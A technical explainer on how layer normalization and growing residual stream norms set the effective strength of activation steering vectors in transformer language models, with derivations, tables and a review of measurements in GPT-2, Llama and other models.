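# How layer normalization and residual stream norms change the strength of steering vectors

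## What a steering vector is and where normalization acts on it

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while the model is running, to change what it writes. The model's weights stay the same. Steering vectors have made models flatter their users, refuse more requests, or drift toward the subject of weddings whatever the prompt. The researcher must choose a layer at which to add the vector and a coefficient that scales it. The same vector with the same coefficient can have no noticeable effect at one layer and ruin the output at another.

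*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the same few steering coefficients across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Large coefficients reduced accuracy at the early layers, and later layers generally did better. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, found the same problem with models from three families. They judged that any single value would be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another, so they did not use one value for all sites.

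A steering vector's strength depends largely on scale. The activations it is added to have larger norms at some layers than at others, and in most current models, normalization rescales these activations to a fixed size before later layers use them.

### The residual stream and the pre-norm block

The models in this report are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector of d numbers for each token position. d is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. The vector starts as an embedding, a stored representation of the token, and each layer then adds another vector to it. This running total is the residual stream, written h. Its norm, written r, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

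Each layer (or block) contains two sublayers. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. The vector that either of them adds to the residual stream is its write. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks, so 64 writes land on top of the embedding before the model produces an output. In the design known as pre-norm, one block computes

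h′ = h + Attn(N(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(N(h′))

where N is a normalization layer, the operation that does the rescaling. The h outside the brackets is the important part. N produces a rescaled copy for the sublayer to read, and the sublayer adds its write to the original, which N has not touched. The residual stream therefore runs from the first block to the last at whatever length the sum of the writes happens to give it. The same holds for anything a researcher puts there. As Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, point out, a steering vector added at one layer persists through these additions all the way to the output, whatever else it sets off in the sublayers along the way.

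One more normalization layer waits at the end. After the last block the model computes

logits = W N(h)

where W is the unembedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits are the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. So a pre-norm model has no path from a steering vector to the output that avoids normalization. The vector either passes through a sublayer, which reads a normalized copy, or goes straight to the end and meets the final normalization layer there.

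The first transformers instead applied N after the addition, to the sum h + Attn(h), and so rescaled the stream itself at every step. In such a post-norm model (BERT is the best known), the next normalization layer would rescale the steering vector together with everything else in the stream. Xiong, Yang and colleagues proved in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) that the post-norm design has large gradients near the output layer at the start of training, which is why it needs a slow warm-up of the learning rate. Their pre-norm models trained without a warm-up and in much less time. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard.

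### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Two normalization layers are in common use. *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced the older one. For an input vector x with coordinates x₁ to x_d,

LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the d coordinates and σ is their standard deviation, √((1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²). The scale γ and the bias β are parameters that the model learns in training, one value of each per coordinate. The newer operation drops the mean and the bias:

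RMSNorm(x) = γ · x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((1/d) Σ xᵢ²)

The root mean square (RMS) of x is its norm divided by √d, so the output of RMSNorm always has norm √d before γ acts. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean μ from x, and its output also has norm √d before γ and β act.

The vector x = (1, 3) illustrates the difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so LayerNorm (with γ = 1 and β = 0) returns (−1, 1). Its root mean square is √5, so RMSNorm returns about (0.45, 1.34). Both outputs have norm √2. Multiplying x by 10 to get (10, 30) changes neither output.

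Zhang and Sennrich (2019) hypothesized in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* that LayerNorm works because it cancels the scale of its input, and that subtracting the mean contributes little. Their models with RMSNorm, which skips that subtraction, performed about as well as those with LayerNorm, while running time fell by 7% to 64% depending on the model. The output's length is not strictly fixed, because the learned γ stretches some coordinates more than others. It depends on the direction of x but not on the length of x.

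Much of the early steering work used GPT-2, which has LayerNorm. Later open models mostly use RMSNorm. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes RMSNorm as standard in most transformer implementations. Model families also differ in where they place normalization.

| Model family | Normalization layer | Position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm | before each sublayer |
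| Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | RMSNorm | before each sublayer |
| Gemma 2, Gemma 3 | RMSNorm | before and after each sublayer |
| OLMo 2 | RMSNorm | after each sublayer, before the addition |

The Gemma arrangement normalizes the write as well as the copy that the sublayer reads:

h′ = h + N₂(Attn(N₁(h)))

and likewise for the MLP. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, gave this design its current name; *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) uses the older term "sandwich". Kim and colleagues wanted to stop an effect of pre-norm, in which an unusually large write enters the stream and stays there. With N₂ in place the size of a write is nearly constant, and in the models they trained, of up to 3.2 billion parameters, the stream grew more evenly from layer to layer. For steering, the main point is that N₂ acts on the write before the addition. The stream itself remains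 unnormalized, and a steering vector enters it just as it would in Llama.

OLMo 2 is harder to classify. Kim and colleagues group it with Gemma 2, as does *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025). But the OLMo 2 report describes moving normalization from before the sublayers to after them and adding an RMSNorm on the queries and keys (the vectors that attention compares to decide which positions to draw on). If so, the MLP reads the raw stream, and an account of steering that assumes sublayers read normalized copies of the stream only partly applies to OLMo 2.

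### Making a steering vector and adding it

The current form of the method comes from two 2023 papers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023) subtracted the activations of one prompt from those of another, such as "Hate" from "Love", and added the result to the model's activations as it processed new text. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli et al., 2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of prompt pairs, which makes the vector less noisy.

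The average is what researchers call a difference-of-means vector. For n pairs of examples,

v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ is the residual stream at a chosen layer on an example that shows the behaviour, and hᵢ⁻ is the residual stream at the same layer on its opposite. Panickssery and colleagues built their pairs from multiple-choice questions. Both members of a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the answer letter that matches the behaviour and the other with the letter that does not. They recorded the activations at that letter, so whatever the question itself contributes should cancel in the subtraction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used generated text instead: 500 responses written to display a trait and 500 that were not, with the activations averaged over all the tokens of each response before the subtraction.

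Some other methods apply principal component analysis to the differences, and one works on individual attention heads. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews four methods and adopts the difference of means because it is simpler and well supported. A known weakness of this method is that the subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets of examples, including unwanted ones. When Xenos and colleagues deliberately drew about 90% of their examples from one cluster of topics, the steering score of a mean-based vector fell by 46%, and its cosine with the direction of the planted topic reached 0.85. Changing the coefficient cannot fix this problem, because the error is in the vector's direction.

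The difference v has a length of its own, which varies between behaviours and layers. Dividing by that length leaves the unit direction u = v / ‖v‖, and additive steering is then

h → h + αu

with α as the coefficient. Because u has length 1, α is exactly the length of the addition, in the same raw units as the activations. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Studies differ in which token positions receive the steering vector and where within the block it is added. Turner and colleagues added their vector near the start of the prompt, Panickssery and colleagues at every position after the user's prompt, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues at every position of the input. Within the block, researchers usually add the vector to the residual stream after both sublayers have added their outputs. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a reason for this choice in *Weight Updates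 as Activation Shifts*. In the Llama model they measured, the MLP's output had only 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the whole block's output, so an intervention on the MLP alone misses what attention and the earlier layers contribute. They studied additions trained to imitate fine-tuning, so their evidence applies to difference-of-means vectors only by analogy.

### Coefficient and relative strength

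Published coefficients are hard to compare, partly because many papers multiply v rather than u. Turner and colleagues report that their coefficients are typically below 15, and that adding a wedding vector at layer 20 of GPT-2 XL with a coefficient of +100 produced broken sentences about a wedding. Readers can't tell how large that addition was without the length of v, or how large it was relative to the residual stream without also knowing the stream's length at layer 20. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that the convention is still to report raw units, with no adjustment between models.

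Relative strength supplies the missing comparison. It is the length of the addition divided by the norm of the residual stream that it joins:

η = α / r

When the coefficient α is negative, η uses its absolute value. An η of 0.1 means the added vector is a tenth as long as the activation it is added to, and an η of 1 means the two are equally long.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the average residual stream norm at the layers chosen for steering was about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A coefficient of 10 gives η ≈ 0.006 for Qwen, 0.013 for Gemma and 0.29 for Llama. The paper accordingly sweeps coefficients up to 1,000 for Qwen, 400 for Gemma and 10 for Llama. These limits correspond to η ≈ 0.63, 0.52 and 0.29, which are of the same order of magnitude.

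The definition does not specify which r to use, and the norm differs between tokens as well as between layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) divides by the mean norm at the steered layer, measured on ordinary text without steering. Xenos and colleagues instead set the addition at each token to a chosen fraction of that token's own norm. These two methods can use quite different norms. In the Qwen model above, the mean of 1,577 came from the prompt, including the chat template's formatting tokens, while generated tokens averaged about 840. A coefficient of 1,000 therefore gives η ≈ 0.63 with the prompt mean and 1.19 with the generated-token mean.

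Raj also shows how to convert results into η when a paper scales v. His experiments rescale all the behaviour vectors at a layer to their mean length m, then multiply them by a number between −2 and 2. The length of the added vector is this multiplier times m, and dividing that length by r gives η. He reports both the multiplier and η for each setting, because giving the vectors in a layer equal length does not make multipliers comparable across layers or models.

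Panickssery and colleagues took a vector made at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and added it at other layers with the same multiplier. The effect was even stronger at some earlier layers than at layer 13, and it dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information, so further changes come too late. But the norm of the residual stream generally grows with depth, so a vector of constant length has a larger η at early layers, which would also make its effect stronger there. They acknowledge in their limitations section that using one multiplier for all layers could skew the finding about which layer is best. Telling the two explanations apart would require repeating the sweep at constant η, with α scaled in proportion to r at each layer.

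## How normalization rescales an added vector

After a researcher adds αu to the residual stream, the next sublayer reads a rescaled copy of the sum. With RMSNorm, and leaving aside the learned scale γ for now, that copy is

N(h + αu) = √d (h + αu) / ‖h + αu‖

The coefficient α appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A larger α adds more of u to the sum, but it also makes the sum longer, and the normalization layer divides everything in the sum by that length. In most cases, doubling α therefore less than doubles the amount of u that reaches the sublayer, and it reduces the amount of everything else. The size of both effects depends on the relative strength η = α/r and on the alignment c, the cosine of the angle between h and u.

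### An addition perpendicular to the stream

The algebra is simplest when h and u are perpendicular, so that c = 0. This is a fair first approximation, because two unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖h + αu‖ = √(r² + α²) = r√(1 + η²)

Write ĥ for h/r, the unit vector in the direction of h. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by r gives

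N(h + αu) = √d (ĥ + ηu) / √(1 + η²)

The normalized output depends on α and r only through their ratio, η = α/r. Its component along u is η/√(1 + η²) of its length, and the original content shrinks to 1/√(1 + η²) of its former size. The direction turns from h toward u by an angle whose tangent is η.

| η | Part along u | Original content remaining | Turn toward u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 6° |
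| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 27° |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 84° |

Raising η from 0.1 to 1 makes the part along u seven times larger, but raising it from 1 to 10 makes that part only 1.4 times larger. In the limit of large η, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, the sublayer's input is √d u and contains no information about the original text.

The values in the column for the original content fall as η grows, even though the researcher subtracted nothing from h. An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of the coordinates it reads. Suppose one neuron's weights pick out a direction for French text that is perpendicular to u. At η = 2, the neuron's weighted sum falls to 45% of its usual value. The components of h along all other directions perpendicular to u shrink by the same factor, including any that represent the topic and grammar of the prompt.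 The loss is roughly η²/2 for small η, which comes to 0.5% at η = 0.1, and it reaches 11% at η = 0.5 and 29% at η = 1. The part along u grows in proportion to η when η is small, so a weak addition puts in new content while barely shrinking the old.

The output has the same length whatever the coefficient, so steering can change only its direction. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that for activations of fixed norm, adding a vector is equivalent to rotating h by less than 180 degrees within the plane that contains h and the steering direction. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to design networks whose residual stream keeps a constant norm from layer to layer. Each write rotates the stream there, and the designer has to choose how the length of the write determines the angle. Adding a perpendicular write and then rescaling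 gives an angle of arctan η, where η is now the length of the write divided by the norm of the stream. This angle approaches 90 degrees as η grows. An earlier design, GeoNorm, with its step size set to 1, rotates the stream by η radians instead, with no upper limit. The two angles differ by less than 0.02 degrees at η = 0.1, but at η = 2 the arctan rule gives 63 degrees and GeoNorm gives 115.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) measured how far a single typo, the swap of one letter for its neighbour on the keyboard, turns the activation at the affected token. The average was between 43 and 56 degrees across three models, compared with a baseline of about 35 degrees between activations from different prompts. A perpendicular steering vector needs η ≈ 0.69 to turn the activation by 35 degrees and η between 0.93 and 1.48 to match the typos. A perpendicular vector as long as the activation itself therefore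 turns it about as far as a typo does. The comparison is loose because a typo disturbs one token and probably moves its activation to a place that other text also reaches, whereas steering usually pushes every token in the same direction.

### When the stream already points partly along u

For any other alignment, split h into a part along u and a part perpendicular to it:

h = r(cu + √(1 − c²) v)

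where v is a unit vector perpendicular to u. Adding αu changes only the first term, and the length of the sum becomes r√(1 + 2cη + η²). The new alignment is therefore

c′ = (c + η) / √(1 + 2cη + η²)

and normalization multiplies everything perpendicular to u by 1/√(1 + 2cη + η²). Setting c = 0 gives back the table.

The effect of an addition depends heavily on the starting alignment. An addition with η = 0.5 raises the alignment from 0 to 0.45, but from 0.9 only to 0.95. If the activation starts out pointing away from u, with c = −0.5, the same addition brings the alignment to 0 and shortens the stream to 87% of its former norm, so the content perpendicular to u becomes about 15% larger in the normalized copy. Steering against an existing tendency can therefore amplify the rest of the activation. The perpendicular content falls below its original normalized size only once η exceeds −2c, which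 is 1 in this example.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, solve the formula in the other direction. To bring a token to a chosen alignment t, the coefficient must be

α = r (t√(1 − c²) / √(1 − t²) − c)

Their experiments use target alignments of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For a token that starts perpendicular to u, these targets require η of about 0.10, 0.31, 0.58 and 0.98. The required η rises steeply for higher targets, to 2.06 at 0.9 and 7.02 at 0.99.

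By the formula, a single coefficient also affects tokens differently when their norms are identical but their c values differ. To reach a cosine of 0.7, a token that starts at c = 0.3 needs η ≈ 0.64, and one that starts at c = −0.3 needs η ≈ 1.24, almost twice as much. Xenos and colleagues scale the addition to each token's own norm, which corrects for differences in r but not in c. Aparin and Gaintseva compute a separate coefficient for every token, which corrects for both.

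### Small additions and the Jacobian

When the addition is much shorter than h, calculus gives a simpler description. The Jacobian of N at h is the matrix J that turns a small change δ in the input into the resulting change in the output. A small δ acts on N(h) = √d h/‖h‖ in two ways. It changes the numerator, which contributes √d δ/‖h‖. It also changes the norm by ĥ·δ, the component of δ along h, and dividing by the new norm takes away √d ĥ(ĥ·δ)/‖h‖. Together,

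J = (√d / ‖h‖)(I − ĥĥᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and ĥĥᵀ is the matrix that projects a vector onto h.

Raw coefficients do not carry over between models because of the factor √d/‖h‖. Normalization divides a small added vector by the norm of the activation it is added to. A small vector added at the Llama layer compared earlier therefore moves the normalized activation about 45 times as far, relative to the activation's length, as a vector of the same norm and angle to the residual stream does at the Qwen layer.

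The bracket removes the part of the addition that is parallel to h. That part only changes the length of h, which normalization cancels, so the sublayer receives the same vector with or without it. The rest of the addition has length α√(1 − c²), and the alignment rises at a rate of 1 − c² per unit of η. At c = 0.9 that rate is 0.19, which is why the activation in the earlier example barely moved.

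The linear approximation is accurate only near h. For a perpendicular addition, it gives a component along u of η, while the exact value is η/√(1 + η²). The approximation is 0.5% too high at η = 0.1, 12% too high at η = 0.5, and more than double the exact value at η = 2.

Real normalization layers add two details, and Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, give the exact Jacobian with both included:

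J = (1/s) D (I − hhᵀ/(ds²)), with s = √(‖h‖²/d + ε)

Here D is the diagonal matrix of the learned scales γ, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, s is the root mean square of h. The part of an addition parallel to h no longer vanishes completely, but only a fraction ε/s² of it survives. Chen and colleagues prove from this that J can stretch no vector by more than

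‖γ‖∞ / s

that is, the largest learned scale (in absolute value) divided by the root mean square of the activation. A small addition αu can therefore change the sublayer's input by at most |α|‖γ‖∞/s. This is a ceiling, and a vector that lies mostly in coordinates with small learned scales falls well short of it.

They were interested in training. On the backward pass, RMSNorm multiplies gradients, the signals used to adjust a model's weights, by the transpose of the same matrix, so a token with a very large norm sends a weaker gradient to earlier layers. They argue that this is part of why models develop huge activations at the first token. The bound also applies in the forward direction, the one that matters for steering. Zhang and Sennrich had already found the same kind of matrix in the gradient of the weights in 2019, and showed that multiplying the input by a factor divides the matrix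 by that factor.

The learned scales also complicate comparisons between layers. They multiply the original content and the added vector by the same matrix D, so the table is exact only before D is applied. D may then lengthen or shorten the part along u, depending on which coordinates u occupies. *LayerRoPE* (2026) examined 16 pretrained models from 9 families and found that γ grows and changes direction with depth. Two additions with the same η and alignment, one at an early layer and one at a late layer, turn the stream by the same angle but may change the inputs to their sublayers by different amounts.

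### What changes with LayerNorm

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it divides. Let 1̂ be the uniform direction, the unit vector whose coordinates all equal 1/√d. As *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows, subtracting the mean is the same as removing the component along 1̂. Before γ and the bias act, LayerNorm therefore computes

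N(h) = √d h⊥ / ‖h⊥‖, with h⊥ = h − (h·1̂)1̂

The earlier formulas carry over if h⊥ takes the place of h, and if the addition also loses its component along 1̂. The Jacobian becomes

J = (√d / ‖h⊥‖)(I − 1̂1̂ᵀ − ĥ⊥ĥ⊥ᵀ)

where ĥ⊥ is h⊥ divided by its length. This matrix removes two directions where the RMSNorm matrix removes one. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes the result as a picture: all outputs lie where a flat hyperplane cuts through an ellipsoid.

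Adding 10 to both coordinates of the vector (1, 3) from the previous section gives (11, 13). LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 12, divides by the standard deviation of 1 and returns (−1, 1), the same output as for (1, 3). But RMSNorm returns about (0.45, 1.34) for (1, 3) and about (0.91, 1.08) for (11, 13), which is much closer to the uniform direction. Zhang and Sennrich note that the two operations give the same result when the mean is zero.

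In GPT-2, a researcher could add a uniform vector of any length to the residual stream without changing the model's output, because every sublayer and the final output layer receive the stream through LayerNorm. In Llama, the same vector would change the stream's direction as any other vector does. The difference between the two models is slight for most steering vectors. A random direction in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600 dimensions, typically has a cosine of about 0.025 with 1̂, so removing the uniform part shortens it by well under 1%. The choice of denominator usually matters more, and a few very large coordinates can account for most of the denominator in either operation.

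### Why later writes turn a longer stream less

The sublayer's input carries no information about the length of h, but the stream keeps that length, which affects how much the sublayer's write changes the stream's direction. Suppose a researcher multiplies h by a positive number β (unrelated to the bias in LayerNorm). N(βh) equals N(h), so the next sublayer receives the same input and produces the same write w. The stream becomes βh + w, which points in the same direction as h + w/β. With β = 2, the stream's direction is the same as if the write were half as large.

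The largest turn that a write can cause follows from a small piece of geometry. The sum h + w ends somewhere on a sphere of radius ‖w‖ around the tip of h. If w is shorter than h, the origin lies outside this sphere, and the widest angle belongs to a line from the origin that just touches it. The radius meets that line at a right angle, so

largest turn = arcsin(‖w‖ / ‖h‖)

Adding a vector 30% as long as the residual stream vector h rotates h by at most 17.5 degrees, and by 16.7 degrees if the added vector is perpendicular to h. If the norm of h doubles and the added vector stays the same, these angles fall to 8.6 and 8.5 degrees.

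Steering by addition turns the stream toward u and also changes its norm. A perpendicular addition multiplies the norm by √(1 + η²), which is 1.41 at η = 1 and 2.24 at η = 2. The larger norm makes the new direction harder for later layers to change. If a later write could have turned the original stream by 17.5 degrees, a write of the same length can turn the steered stream by only 12.3 degrees at η = 1 and 7.7 at η = 2. The write's length may change, however, because the sublayer now reads a different direction. A method that rotates h to the same direction and restores its original norm turns the stream without adding this resistance to later changes. After normalization, the next sublayer reads the same vector under both methods, so any difference between them has to arise after that sublayer has written. Aparin and Gaintseva test this by varying β while holding the direction fixed.

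The position of the steered layer limits this effect. Multiplying the stream by β after the last write does not change the output, because only the final normalization layer remains and it removes the scaling. Earlier layers have more writes after them, so the norm can have a larger effect there.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) makes this argument about ordinary pre-norm models, without steering. Two tokens whose streams point the same way but differ in norm get nearly the same write, which turns the shorter stream much further. Since the sublayer doesn't receive the norm as input, training can fit the size of its writes only to the average token, so a write will be too weak for some tokens and too strong for others. The paper also analyzes an idealized network where the stream starts with length 1 and every write has length 1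 and is perpendicular to the stream. After l writes the norm is √(1 + l). The first write turns the stream by 45 degrees, and the 64th, the last in a model as deep as Llama 3.1 8B, turns it by about 7 degrees.

Measurements on trained models support this. Figliolia and Millidge trained small models with 18 to 40 layers and added up the angle through which each token's stream turned. In the standard models, this total rose more and more slowly as they added layers. In their design, which scales each write to the current norm of the stream, it rose roughly in proportion to depth. Their design also removes the part of each write parallel to the stream and adds a learned gate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the norm. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the writes of Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. Relative to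 the stream, the writes stayed about the same size through the first half of the model, then dropped sharply and recovered only in the last few layers. From the middle onward they also tended to point along the stream, and a write parallel to the stream does not turn it.

These findings suggest that later layers do little to counteract a steering vector added in the second half of a large model. But the findings come from unsteered models, and later layers might write differently when steering moves the residual stream to unusual values.

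### How much a given angle matters

The formulas give the angle by which an added vector rotates the residual stream, but not how that rotation affects the model's output, which depends on the weights of every later layer.

As the residual stream grows, the cosine between the steered and unsteered streams would rise somewhat even if the later layers ignored the added vector completely. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added concept vectors to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B and found that this cosine rose back toward 1 over subsequent layers, which they describe as recovery. Suppose η = 1 and u is perpendicular to h, so that the cosine is 0.71 immediately after the addition. If every later write were identical in the two runs and perpendicular to u, the difference between the streams would stay fixed at αu while both streams grew. By the time the norm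 of the unsteered stream had tripled, the cosine would be 0.95. The real writes do differ between the runs and may well counteract the vector, but the cosine alone is not enough to distinguish such a correction from the effect of the growing norm.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested sensitivity directly in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated activations at an early layer by a chosen angle, keeping the norm constant, and measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved. Small angles had little effect, but the response grew beyond a threshold that depended on the direction of the rotation. In six models, directions built from contrasting prompts, much as researchers build steering vectors, took effect at smaller angles than equal mixtures of two such directions. An earlier paper, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream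 of LLMs* (2024), moved gradually from one prompt's activation to another's and found broad regions in which the output hardly changed, with abrupt changes at their borders. Randomly initialized models had no such regions, and the borders grew sharper with training and with model size.

A model's response to a rising coefficient can therefore look very different from the smooth curve in the table. The part along u grows fastest when η is small, but the output may barely change until the stream crosses a border, and then change quickly. Knowing η and the alignment is not enough to predict where this happens. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the change in next-token probabilities and found that the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive ones.

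## How residual stream norms change with depth

The relative strength of a steering vector depends on the norm of the residual stream at the layer where researchers add it. In most language models, that norm rises from the first layers to the last. Two researchers measured the rise in 2023, mainly in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers. They had GPT-4 write dozens of passages in the style of GPT-2's training text, added a few of their own, and recorded the norm at every layer and at every token position except the first.

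Through most of the model, the norms grew roughly exponentially with depth, by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. The norms of single tokens followed the same trend as the averages.

This growth is faster than in the idealized network described earlier, where perpendicular writes of equal length give a norm of √(1 + l) after l writes. With two writes per layer, that norm would grow by a factor of about 2.7 between layers 5 and 41. The norm in GPT-2 XL grows by a factor of 1.045 per layer, or about 4.9 over the same 36 layers. The model's writes must therefore get longer with depth, point partly along the stream, or both.

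The residual stream grew with depth both because the attention and MLP writes got longer and because they pointed partly along the stream. The writes lengthened at about the same rate as the stream, although the attention writes fell behind from around layer 30. If every write had been perpendicular to the stream, the measured lengths would have produced far too little growth, so the writes had to point partly along it. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a layer's total write needs to be only 4.5% as long as the stream if it points exactly along it, but about 30% as long if it is perpendicular.

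### Smaller models, falling norms and the starting token

The residual stream norm of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, grew faster than exponentially with depth. The standard deviation of the stream's coordinates, which is proportional to the norm, rose from about 2 at the first layer to nearly 16 at the last. The norm grew similarly in DistilGPT2, a compressed version of the same model. In most of the other models tested, including Meta's OPT series, it grew exponentially at a steady rate over long stretches of layers.

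In some models from EleutherAI, the research group that trained GPT-Neo and Pythia, norms instead fell in the later layers. This surprised the researchers, who had expected norms only to rise because it should be hard for a sublayer that receives a normalized copy of the stream to cancel what is already there.

The norm followed a different curve at the first token position. GPT-2 XL's input begins with a marker token, whose norm rose sharply in the first layers, levelled off, and shrank after layer 35. Padding tokens had similar curves. The researchers suggested that these norms are predictable because such a token has nothing before it to draw on. Its stream is therefore the same in every prompt, and later layers can learn to cancel part of it exactly. Newer models partly fit this explanation. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) measured the starting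 token of Llama 3.2 3B in eight prompts and found the same norms in all of them, about 594 from layer 5 to layer 20 and 248 at layer 27. In Mistral 7B the norm was also constant across prompts, but it rose at the end instead of falling.

### Two theories of the growth

The growth is puzzling because layer normalization scales the input of every GPT-2 XL sublayer to the same length before applying learned gains, yet later sublayers write longer vectors. The researchers considered two explanations.

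The first theory is that training makes the weights or learned gains larger in later layers, so an input of fixed length produces a longer write. The second is that the length of a write depends on some property of the stream's direction that normalization preserves. One proposed example is the number of features in the stream, where a feature is a direction that represents some property of the text.

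A small calculation illustrates how the second theory could work. Take two inputs of length 1:

x = ½(−1, 1, −1, 1) and y = ½(−1, 1, 1, 1)

If features accumulate with depth, the vectors that layers add to the residual stream could get longer without any growth in the weights. For example, one neuron has weights 100·(−1, 1, −1, 1) and another has 100·(−1, 0, 1, 0). The input x gives the two neurons values of 200 and 0, while y gives 100 and 100. A sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, turns these into about (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). The output for y is 26% longer, although x and y have the same length.

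If the weights determine the length of the vectors each layer writes to the residual stream, a researcher can measure the norm at each layer once and expect it to hold for most text. If the number of features in the stream determines that length, a steering vector could lengthen later writes because it adds a feature.

### The tests on the weights

To test the attention layers, the researchers looked at the matrices that determine what each head writes once it has chosen which tokens to draw on. The overall size of these matrices grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention writes, which supports the first theory. But when they passed a random normalized vector through all 25 matrices in a GPT-2 XL layer and added the results, the sum was about five times longer than the attention writes in the running model. They suggested that real attention may favour the first token, whose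 contribution may be small, or that random vectors are a poor substitute for real activations.

For the MLP layers they used only random inputs, which they drew from a normal distribution, normalized, and fed to the MLP of every layer. Since these inputs did not depend on depth, any growth in the outputs had to come from the layers themselves. The outputs grew at the expected rate only between layers 30 and 43, and they were again much longer than the real writes. Random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real activations did.

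The growth was also hard to locate inside the MLP. No weight matrix, measured alone, grew at the expected rate. The share of active neurons rose exponentially, even for random inputs, but only from layer 5 to around layer 20. The researchers concluded that much of the growth comes from the weights, but said they did not fully understand the mechanism.

Their software merged the learned gains γ of the normalization layers into the weights that follow them, so the growth they found in the weights could partly be growth in γ. *LayerRoPE* found that γ grew in newer models, mostly in the normalization layers before the MLPs. In Llama 2 7B, about 99% of the coordinates of γ followed nearly the same upward curve, so γ acted much like a single multiplier per layer. γ showed no clear trend in the normalization layers before attention, or in those before the MLPs in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and the first Gemma.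 Larger gains can explain longer MLP writes in some model families, but longer attention writes must have another cause.

### Why old content is easier to overshadow than to delete

The researchers tested how the norm grows, but only guessed at why training would favour growth. Suppose a later layer would predict better without some earlier content v in the stream. The direct way to remove v is to write −v, but the sublayer receives only a normalized copy of the stream, in which the length of v depends on everything else in the stream. It therefore has no direct way to recover the true length of v. If it writes −5 units along v, it cancels v completely when v is 5 units long, leaves half of v when v is 10 units long, and leaves a vector pointing opposite to v when v is shorter than 5 units.

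Overshadowing avoids this problem because if each layer writes a little more than the one before, older content becomes a smaller part of the normalized copy without any sublayer having to compute its length. At 4.5% growth per layer, content that later layers don't renew falls to half its original share in about 16 layers.

The researchers saw a problem with their explanation, because training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that should discourage this kind of growth. OPT and GPT-Neo were trained with fairly strong weight decay, and their norms still grew over long stretches of layers. The researchers first took this as a sign that the growth must be useful enough to outweigh the penalty. They later added that many training setups exempt the normalization gains from weight decay, which lets a model amplify what its sublayers read without being penalized.

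The starting token is consistent with the guess, since its fixed norm makes exact cancellation possible. The falling norms in the EleutherAI models are harder to reconcile with it. The researchers proposed that those models might predict the residual stream's scale well enough to cancel some content, but they didn't test this.

### One coefficient at two depths

Suppose the residual stream in GPT-2 XL has norm 100 at layer 5, where a steering vector of length 50 gives η = 0.5. By layer 41, the stream's norm has grown by a factor of 1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9, to about 488, so a vector of length 50 added there has η ≈ 0.10. If the vector is perpendicular to the stream, the component of the sublayer's input along u falls from 0.45 of the input's length to 0.10, by the formula derived earlier. Restoring η = 0.5 at layer 41 would take a coefficient of 244.

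The ratio is also 0.10 at layer 41 if the researcher adds the vector at layer 5 and no layer in between writes anything along u. The vector still has length 50, but the stream's norm is now 488 or slightly more, so the vector's share has shrunk by the same factor.

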